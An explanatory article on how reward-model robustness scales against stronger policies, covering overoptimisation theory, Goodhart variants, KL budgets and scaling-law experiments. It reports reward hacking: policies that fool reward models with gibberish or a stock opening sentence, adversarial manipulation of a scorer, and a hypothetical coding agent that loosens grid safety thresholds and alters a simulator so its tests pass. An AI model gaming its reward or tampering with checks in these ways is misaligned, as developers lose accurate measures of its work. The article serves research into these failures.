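# How the robustness of reward models scales against stronger policies

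## What it means for a reward model to keep pace with a policy

A reward model is a learned model that scores an AI system's outputs during training, in place of human judgement. The system being trained is called the policy, and its outputs may be answers or moves in a game. Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so it works as a search for high scores. Some outputs score well because they are good and others because the reward model is wrong about them, and a harder search finds more of both.

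Developers keep scaling up both reward models and policies. Larger reward models with more training data should make fewer mistakes, but stronger policies should find more of the mistakes that remain. A reward model keeps pace if the effort needed to exploit it grows at least as fast as the effort the policy puts into finding exploits. To test this, researchers need to measure both kinds of effort and use a fixed standard for what counts as failure.

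### From comparisons to a score

The usual recipe begins with people who read a prompt and two answers and mark the answer they prefer. Developers then take a language model, attach a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole until preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training rule from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

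P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))),

and training minimises −log P over the choices that people made. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of two points means a preference probability of 88 per cent. Only differences count, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The rule also constrains scores only on the kind of text that people compared. Given text unlike any of it, the reward model still returns a number, and nothing in the data settles what that number should be.

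Developers use the trained reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons from 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters.

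Some reward models output something other than one number per answer. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. A judge, also called a generative reward model, writes its verdict as text, sometimes after written reasoning.

A value model estimates how well things will turn out from a given state, such as the chance of winning from a Go position or the reward still to come in a half-written answer. Its training targets usually come from the current policy's own attempts, so they change as the policy changes, whereas a reward model's labels stay fixed. In language-model training, the value model mostly supplies a baseline, and the algorithm reinforces steps that lead to more reward than the value model predicted. A Go program uses the estimates more directly, to guide its search for a move. The estimates are also easier to check in Go, because the end of the game shows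 whether they were right, and an essay or a piece of advice has no comparable result.

### How far a policy has moved

To detect exploitation, an experimenter needs a reference score to compare with the reward model's score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The score that the policy optimises is the proxy reward, and the reference score that stands in for the true objective is the gold reward. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

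Optimisation pressure means how hard the process searches the proxy. Researchers express it in samples, training steps, compute, or KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over answers y from π of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a policy kept only the best thousandth of its original answers, in their original proportions, its KL divergence from the original policy would be log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

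Developers often subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence, from the reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the policy that maximises this penalised reward, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales. If β is 0.1, an answer that starts out a million times less probable than another needs a score only 1.4 points higher to become equally probable. The penalty therefore discourages strange text, but a large enough error in the reward model will outweigh it.

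For best-of-N the standard formula is

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

| N | KL by the formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate over one ordinary sample, by the proxy's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.90% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-N curve on data up to N = 1,000 and then checked its prediction at N = 60,000. Sampling sixty times as much increased the KL divergence from the initial policy by about four nats.

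Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. With two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when the N samples almost never repeat, which is a fair assumption for paragraphs of text but not for yes-or-no questions.

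KL values are also of little use for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimisation. Some changes to a policy increase KL without changing the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

### The policy as an attacker

When a policy trains against a frozen reward model, it can submit outputs, receive exact scores, and adjust, as a spammer would like to do with a spam filter. Only the developer's compute budget limits the number of attempts. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) formalizes this adversarial relationship by describing reward learning as a two-player game. One player fits the reward model to all the human data collected so far, and the other, labeled the "adversary", trains a policy to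 score as high as it can on that model. People then judge the policy's outputs, and their judgments are added to the data for the next round. Freezing the reward model removes this last step, so the policy can exploit the model's errors until training ends.

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model from its scores alone. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trained a policy this way while a fixed random permutation swapped the tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes in) of every answer, so that the reward model received nonsense. An output counted as a successful attack if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. About 1 per cent of outputs did so before training, and all of them did by the end. The nonsense averaged a reward of 43.8, against 17.5 for GPT-5's answers.

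Ordinary training differs from an adversarial attack because the policy starts from a language model that already writes sensible text. A KL penalty or a short training run keeps the policy close to that model, and many of the reward model errors that an attacker could find lie far from it. The developer also controls both the policy and the reward model, and can stop training or retrain the reward model, whereas the owner of a spam filter has no control over the spammer.

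A policy can exploit a reward model without intending to deceive. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. Rewording the policy's solutions without changing their mathematics removed 43 per cent of the gain in reward, so a good part of what the policy had learned was style. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward model is designed to detect mistakes, and that sentence contains none. A policy this small would probably have solved few of these problems under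 any scorer, so the low accuracy is less telling than the near-perfect reward.

The Qwen model had resisted a more deliberate attack. Tiwari and colleagues had used its gradients, which show how each change to the input would move the score, to search for up to 100 tokens to insert into eight flawed solutions to raise their scores. The scores fell instead, from 0.66 to 0.44 with 100 tokens. That attack could only add to a flawed solution, which is scored by its worst step, whereas the policy could drop the solution altogether. A reward model that resists one kind of search may therefore fail quickly under another, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced it.

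In Go, the attacker is an explicit adversary, an agent that researchers train by rewarding it for beating one particular opponent. They keep that opponent, the victim, fixed during training.

### What can grow on each side

"Stronger policy" has three senses, and evidence about one of them need not carry over to the others.

A stronger policy can mean one produced by more search against the same reward model, either with a larger N in best-of-N sampling or with more steps of reinforcement learning. This kind of strength is the easiest to vary, and most of the careful measurements concern it.

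A stronger policy can also mean a larger model. A larger policy starts with better answers, so it has less to gain from the reward model. It may also find the reward model's errors with less search, but Gao and colleagues could compare only two policy sizes to test this, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

A stronger policy can also mean one that is able to reason about how it is scored. A policy that learns by trial and error has to find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. A policy that can work out what the reward model is likely to reward could write the exploit at the first attempt, in which case the number of samples or nats would badly understate the pressure on the reward model. Gao and colleagues use the term "adversarial Goodhart" for a policy actively manipulating the proxy, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.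 They judged their own GPT-3-family policies too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once policies could.

Developers can also scale up the scorer in several ways. They can give it more parameters. They can train it on more data, either ordinary comparisons or, in adversarial training, inputs found by searching for ones that fool it. Or they can spend more compute on each judgement, by having a judge reason at length before its verdict or by averaging several reward models. The equivalent in Go is the number of visits, the positions a program examines before each move. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Zaremba and colleagues which suggests that more compute at the time of use makes language models more robust.

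The developer pays for data once, whereas extra parameters and longer reasoning add compute to every judgement, and a training run may need millions of judgements. An attacker also needs more compute, because each query to the reward model takes more.

### A criterion for keeping pace

Howe and colleagues supply the most usable test, from work on text classifiers. They measure failure by the attack success rate: the share of inputs judged correctly before an attack that are judged wrongly after it. Leaving out the inputs that the model got wrong anyway separates a lack of robustness from a lack of ability. They fix that rate at 2 per cent and ask how much compute an attacker needs to reach it as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If A is the attack compute and D the defence compute, a straight line on logarithmic axes corresponds to

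A = c · D^s.

The constant c sets how much compute an attack needs at a given level of defence. The exponent s, the offence–defence slope, is the percentage by which attack compute must rise to keep the same success rate when defence compute rises by one per cent. If s is 1, doubling both leaves the success rate unchanged. If s is below 1, doubling both favours the attacker, and if it is above 1, the defender. Howe and colleagues measured slopes below 1 at every model size they tested.

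If s were 0.7, an invented figure, a defender who used ten times as much compute would force the attacker to use 10^0.7, or about five, times as much. An attacker who started with just enough compute and also increased it tenfold would then have about twice what the attack requires. To cancel a tenfold rise in attack compute, the defender would have to use 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times as much. If both sides increased their compute a thousandfold, the attacker would have nearly eight times what the attack requires.

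All this holds for a scorer of one size, and a larger model may have a different c, a different s, or both. Suppose that s stays at 0.7, but that with every tenfold increase in defence compute the developer also moves to a larger model, which doubles c. Each step then multiplies the compute needed for an attack by ten (five from the extra defence and two from the larger model), so the defender keeps pace even though every model has a slope below 1. A slope below 1 at each size therefore means that adversarial training alone will not let a model of fixed size keep pace, but reward models can still do so if moving to larger ones raises c or s enough. The compute used to pretrain the larger model also matters, and D leaves it out because it counts only adversarial training.

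The criterion needs one change to apply to policies, because a training run pushes up an average score over many prompts rather than trying to flip a verdict on one input. The nearest equivalent of A is the optimisation pressure at which the gold reward stops rising. A reward model would keep pace if this threshold rose at least as fast as the pressure developers apply. An experiment that scales only the policy's search or only the reward model measures one side of that comparison, so it can't provide a slope.

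## What theory says about errors under stronger search

Whether and how soon gold reward stops rising depends on the kind of error the reward model makes. Some errors only slow a policy's progress, while others cancel or reverse it once the search is strong enough.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the standard classification of four ways in which optimising a proxy breaks its link with the goal.

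Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random error. The outputs with the highest scores tend to be good but also to have errors that raised their scores, so their true quality is lower on average than their scores.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches outputs for which the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better. A policy that keeps lengthening its answers will pass the point where that was true. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The learned rule may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the world may work differently beyond some boundary.

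Causal Goodhart happens when optimization acts on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy knowingly manipulates its scorer, is the only kind that needs a second agent with goals of its own.

These effects respond differently to more search. The regressional gap between score and quality widens steadily as scores rise. The extremal effect can be absent from every small experiment and then appear suddenly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it harder to anticipate for that reason, and compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant note that with causal effects, an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one. The adversarial effect depends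 more on the policy's ability to reason than on the number of samples.

### Independent normal error

Let X be the gold reward of an answer and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Suppose that both are normally distributed and that they are independent. The best straight-line prediction of X from the proxy has a slope equal to the covariance of X with X + Z, divided by the variance of X + Z. Independence makes the covariance Var(X) and the variance Var(X) + Var(Z). For normal variables the straight line is also the exact average, so

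E[X | proxy = u] = E[X] + (u − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the error has the same variance as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of gold reward. If the error has nine times the variance, each extra point adds a tenth of a point. This kind of error therefore reduces the gain in gold reward but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds for error with any distribution if the error stays within a narrow enough range.

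For large N, the highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the slope gives a gold gain from best-of-N of about ρσ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and ρ is its correlation with the proxy. If the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, ρ is 0.71, and best-of-N needs a few thousand samples to match what a perfect scorer gets from 100. A better reward model would reduce the number of samples needed, but further search would never be harmful, even with a poor one.

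Gao and colleagues observed that gold reward rose and then fell. They concluded that their reward models' errors either violated these assumptions about noise or included other kinds of Goodhart effect, and they expected extremal Goodhart to explain most of the fall.

### Rare, very large errors

The assumption that errors are normally distributed can fail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a above zero, so very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty gives no guarantee against such errors. If the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy within that limit has an average proxy score above the target.

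The proof builds the policy by taking all outputs that score above some high threshold t, raising their combined probability to c/t, and scaling down the other probabilities so that the total stays 1. The average score rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the outputs now scores at least t. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly (c/t) · log((c/t) / P), where P is the original probability of scoring above t. If the scores have a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises.

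In an invented example, P is 1/t³ and c is 10. The policy gains at least ten points with 0.15 nats of KL divergence at t = 1,000, and with 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If P were e^(−t) instead, a light tail, the same construction would use about 10 nats at either threshold.

In the heavy-tailed case, a policy this close to its starting point cannot have changed its average gold reward by much, provided gold reward itself is light-tailed. "Catastrophic" here means only that gold reward ends no higher than it began. The theorem also does not show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case gold reward could grow too.

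They found the same division when they modelled search as keeping only outputs that score above a rising threshold. If the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward of the surviving outputs returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, because nearly all of them passed because of error alone. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) goes further, showing that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. An output with an extreme score is then likely to be worse than one with a merely high score.

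Light tails lead to the opposite conclusion. If error and gold reward are independent and both light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, then gold reward grows without bound as the developer relaxes the KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 passages written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. A gradient-guided search found an input that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reasonable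 evidence that a KL penalty offers some protection with these two models, but weaker evidence about the far tail, since trained policies can reach scores that sampling misses, as *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* showed.

A developer can also rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, for instance with a judge that scores out of ten. But a bounded score can still be wrong, and clipping the reward does harm where the true reward has large extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to seek very large gains and avoid very large losses.

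### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed reward errors should have prevented overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' policies, but they did not. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails, because the outputs that a reward model overrates most may also tend to be bad. Their other possible explanations are that a better search might uncover heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them.

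Error that depends on gold reward can do damage even when it is unbiased and light-tailed. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model exactly scores answers more than one standard deviation from the average. It adds normal error to the rest, with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then nearly all go to middling answers with lucky errors, because errors large enough to produce those scores are more common than answers good enough to earn them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the limit of gold reward under unlimited search as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middling band, because answers there need slightly less luck to pass a high threshold. Either limit is modest, whereas gold reward would keep rising indefinitely if the normal error were independent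 of it.

Developers can miss this problem if they test a reward model only by its average error on ordinary answers. In this example, that average was zero, and a large test set would have confirmed it, but the search stopped because of where the errors fell.

### Features missing from the proxy

A noise-free proxy can still fail if it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes depend on the same limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

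Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The designers reward a proxy, the sum of only the first two, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit of each rewarded attribute and 7 of each omitted one (figures chosen here for easy arithmetic), for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources to the rewarded attributes, utility rises to 20 when all four stand at 5. The proxy can still rise, so the system continues until the rewarded attributes reach 7.07 each and the omitted ones reach zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start, while the proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1.

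Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a loss of this kind is unavoidable under two conditions. First, changing the state of the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which follows if returns diminish in a suitable way. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. If that attribute can fall low enough, utility ends up below any given level. This holds whichever attributes the designer chose and whatever algorithm the robot uses, provided that the robot optimises completely.

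A learned reward model has no explicit list of attributes, but it can miss qualities that its labellers couldn't check, such as whether a cited source exists. Limits on answer length also force trade-offs between the qualities the model rewards and those it misses. The theorem applies to learned reward models only to the extent that these trade-offs exist. It also doesn't specify how much search it takes to reach the turning point, so developers can't use it to predict whether a larger reward model would move that point further away.

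The same model contains a remedy, which is to keep updating the proxy. If the person rewards the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, and the robot wastes no resources, then small increases in the proxy also increase utility. The person can replace the proxy before the robot leaves the region where this holds, and repeat. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react. For reward models, the counterpart is collecting new labels as the policy changes, and doing so more often when it changes faster.

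A proxy reward that is wrong in only one state can still keep an agent from its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a world where the only error is in an intermediate state that is useful for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M but commits the agent to a very long wait before it can try again. The proxy wrongly gives M/20 for each moment spent in the intermediate state, so an agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays there permanently and never reaches the goal. Policies that act over many steps are exposed to this failure because they can exploit the same error repeatedly.

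### How much feedback a fixed objective needs

These results describe the effects of a given error. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer must convey for a fixed objective to remain safe when a very capable agent fully optimises it. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent achieves them.

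In this model, performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. The first baseline is the value of acting with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of competently optimising an arbitrary objective, such as the output of a randomly initialised network. A superintelligent robot doing this would rearrange the world into something that nobody wants. Incompetent agents are therefore safe in this model, and a catastrophe requires an agent that is competent at pursuing the wrong objective.

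Their main theorem sets a minimum on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/a) · D.

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single chosen outcome. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold, and the second's is the value of optimising an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation. D grows as safe outcomes become harder to identify. The factor 1/a arises because the designer must supply a long list of safe outcomes in case some turn out to be unreachable.

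With an invented threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.001 for the second coin, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A yes-or-no comparison conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion of them. Marklund and colleagues have far larger quantities in mind, perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome, and millions or billions of outcomes.

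The theorem assumes that rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. But reward models are useful because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the result to clusters of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the requirement stays large because the outcomes in a cluster are about equally hard to reach. This argument may fail for broad clusters. An exact sequence of events on a power grid may be almost impossible to bring about, while the cluster "the power stays on" may nearly always be reachable. If rewards were constant across clusters that broad, a would be close to 1, and the requirement in the invented example would drop back to about 4 bits.

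Marklund and colleagues respond to optimism about broad categories by arguing that a strong agent finds the exceptions. In their power grid example, designers reward a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could patch either failure once they knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

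They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, optimised with some positive amount of pressure, does better than acting without information. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The result gives no formula for how much pressure to use.

### How much search a dataset can support

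*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives such a formula for a simpler setting. It is the theoretical result closest to the question of whether reward models can keep pace with stronger policies, because the formula includes both the developer's data and the policy's search.

Their model treats training as selection from a pool of possible responses. Each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible, meaning a candidate answer, with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses. Nobody knows the rewards when choosing the pairs, or which responses a future prompt will admit. The base policy picks an admissible response without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. An informed policy sees the comparisons and may move up to K nats from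 the base policy. Its average gain over μ, written Δ, obeys

Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Either the search budget K or the number of comparisons M sets the limit, whichever allows less.

The first half of the proof bounds the gain in terms of K. Under the base policy, the chosen response's reward is normally distributed. By a standard inequality, a shift of K nats can raise its mean by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

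The second half concerns M. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible. The policy therefore cannot do better than Z, the value of the best response in that group, or zero if none beats the mean. For any t > 0, the average of e^(tZ) is at most the sum of the candidates' contributions, which is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms bounds the average of Z by log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

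The second half would hold even if annotators reported the exact gold reward of every response they saw. Actual annotators only compare responses, which gives less information, so the bound may overstate how well the policy can do.

To show that the bound has roughly the right form, Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes close to it. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which takes at most M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. For each prompt, about p√(2M) of the ranked responses are admissible. The policy draws a random subset of up to e^K of these and chooses the highest ranked. Choosing the best of s responses instead of a random one uses at most log s nats, so the policy stays within budget. Its gain is at least a constant times σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}), provided that p√(2M) is at least 4. For large budgets, the constant approaches √2.

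Noisy labels do not change the form. Aouad and colleagues rank each response by its share of wins, and the loss from misranking goes to zero as the number of ranked responses grows.

They describe the two bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other, which is accurate when p is close to 1 or M is extremely large. But with p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, the factor is about 2.1, and with M = 600 the construction does not apply.

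The table shows the p = 1 case for the range of M in their experiment. Its figures are calculated from the formulas, with the number of samples taken as e^K.

| Comparisons, M | Upper bound on gain | Search after which the upper bound is flat | Search that the construction can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8σ | 7.1 nats, or 1,201 samples | 3.5 nats, or 35 samples |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 13.3 nats, or 600,001 samples | 6.7 nats, or 775 samples |
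| Increase | 1.4σ | 500-fold | 22-fold |

Five hundred times as much data thus raises the ceiling on improvement by little more than a third, but increases the amount of search the data can support between 22-fold and 500-fold. If comparisons count as the defender's effort and samples as the attacker's, the equivalent of the offence–defence slope is between 0.5 and 1. Aouad and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it measures the point where further search stops helping, which is milder than successful exploitation. By this measure, if a developer scaled data and best-of-N sampling at the same rate, the data would at best keep up with the sampling. The theory does not include reward-model size, so it does not show whether a larger model would extract more from the same data.

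It also has no term for fresh labels on the policy's latest outputs, because the pairs must be chosen in advance. Aouad and colleagues list collecting preferences adaptively as future work.

Past the budget, the upper bound is flat, but the theorem does not imply that gold reward falls. The proxy in the construction gives every response its expected gold reward given the data, so unfamiliar responses get the average score and a policy has nothing to exploit. A real reward model can give unfamiliar text a very high score. How far gold reward falls when a policy searches too hard depends on this overconfidence, which the theory does not describe.

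### The test of the data law

To test the predicted dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. In each condition they compared ten versions of the proxy, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, applied best-of-N with values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

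They repeated this with exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 responses as an ideal KL-penalised policy would. For the two smaller proxies, they also tried noisy labels, with about a third of the preferences reversed. The table gives R², the share of variation in peak gold reward explained by a curve of the form a + b√log M.

| Proxy size | Labels | R², best-of-N | R², tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
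| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

Curves in √M and M fitted much worse, with R² of 0.803 and 0.571 for the smallest proxy under best-of-N with exact labels. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply in this setting. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. For the same proxy and method, log M had an R² of 0.990 and √log M had 0.992, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. Statistical tests could not separate the two for this proxy, though they favoured √log M for the larger proxies with exact labels. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. They would differ more over another 500-fold increase in data, which would bring as much improvement as the last one under log M but about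 three quarters as much under √log M.

A good fit does not confirm the mechanism behind the formula. Each training response appeared in only one pair, and the test responses appeared in none. In the selection model, such data would give a policy no advantage on the test prompts, because each response's reward is independent of the others. The proxies improved because they generalised, which the model represents only loosely through p. The smallest dataset also provided only one training update and the largest 500, so part of the early improvement may reflect longer training. Results from Gao and colleagues make this somewhat less likely, because in their setup repeating the same data four times left gold reward unchanged, while four times as much new data raised it substantially.

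The gold rewards were not normally distributed either. Aouad and colleagues checked four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The fit held despite this departure from the theory, but that does not show it would hold with heavy-tailed error in the proxy, which the experiment did not vary.

The labels came from a model, so the test cannot show whether human preferences follow the same curve. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. Best-of-N and tilting both choose among responses that an unmodified 4-billion-parameter model had already written, and best-of-8,192 corresponds to only 8.0 nats, well below the 13.3 nats at which the upper bound levels off for the largest dataset. Reinforcement learning can make a policy often produce outputs that the starting model would almost never produce. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, for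 example, a stock opening sentence received full marks from a process reward model. Best-of-8,192 could select that sentence only if the starting model happened to write it as a complete answer in one of the 8,192 samples.

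## Optimising against scalar reward models of different sizes

The formula of Aouad and colleagues relates a dataset to the search it can support, but it has no term for the size of the reward model or of the policy. Gao and colleagues varied both in a 2022 experiment that many later studies of overoptimisation build on. Larger reward models tolerated more optimisation, though this tolerance grew slowly with size. Larger policies did not exceed that tolerance any sooner, but there is much less evidence for this second finding, and other experiments partly contradict it.

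### How the experiment worked

Gao and colleagues reused the set-up of InstructGPT. Their policies were GPT-3-family language models that had already learned from human-written demonstrations. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model, with 6 billion parameters, marked whichever answer it scored higher as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of them for testing and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. (Two smaller proxies did barely better than chance, so they left them out.)

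In the main sweep, the policy always had 1.2 billion parameters and only the reward model's size changed. The policy was optimised against each proxy with best-of-N and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. Afterwards, all scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged zero, and the gold scores were rescaled to a variance of one.

Gold reward on a single question can fall and then recover as the number of samples grows, and the smooth curves appear only after averaging over many questions. In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top choice among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 samples, its top choice was an answer about tornadoes, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. At 30,000 samples,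 the top choice was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

The gold model also rated the pothole answer above the sponge answer, though few people who know the riddle would. Gao and colleagues describe this kind of gap between the labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, so they may make the same mistakes, and those mistakes would not lower the gold score.

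### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues described gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N they fitted

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between reward models, and β here is not the weight of a KL penalty. A larger α makes gold reward climb faster at first, while a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

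Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values into the curves gives the following results.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | α²/4β² | e^(2(α/β − 1)) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
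| KL at which gold reward is back to zero | 4 times the peak KL | e², or 7.4, times the peak KL |

In reinforcement learning with α = 1, gold reward peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats of KL if β is 0.50, and at 1.53 after 11.5 nats if β is 0.45. A 10 per cent fall in β thus lets the policy move 56 per cent further in KL before gold reward starts to fall, but raises the peak by only 12 per cent.

In best-of-N, the same proportional fall in β moves the peak less in nats but greatly increases the number of samples needed to reach it, because KL grows only with the logarithm of N. With α = 1 and an invented β of 0.20, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Lowering β to 0.18 moves it to 7.7 nats, or about 6,100 samples. Gold reward at the peak rises from 1.25 to 1.39, an 11 per cent improvement for more than four times as many samples.

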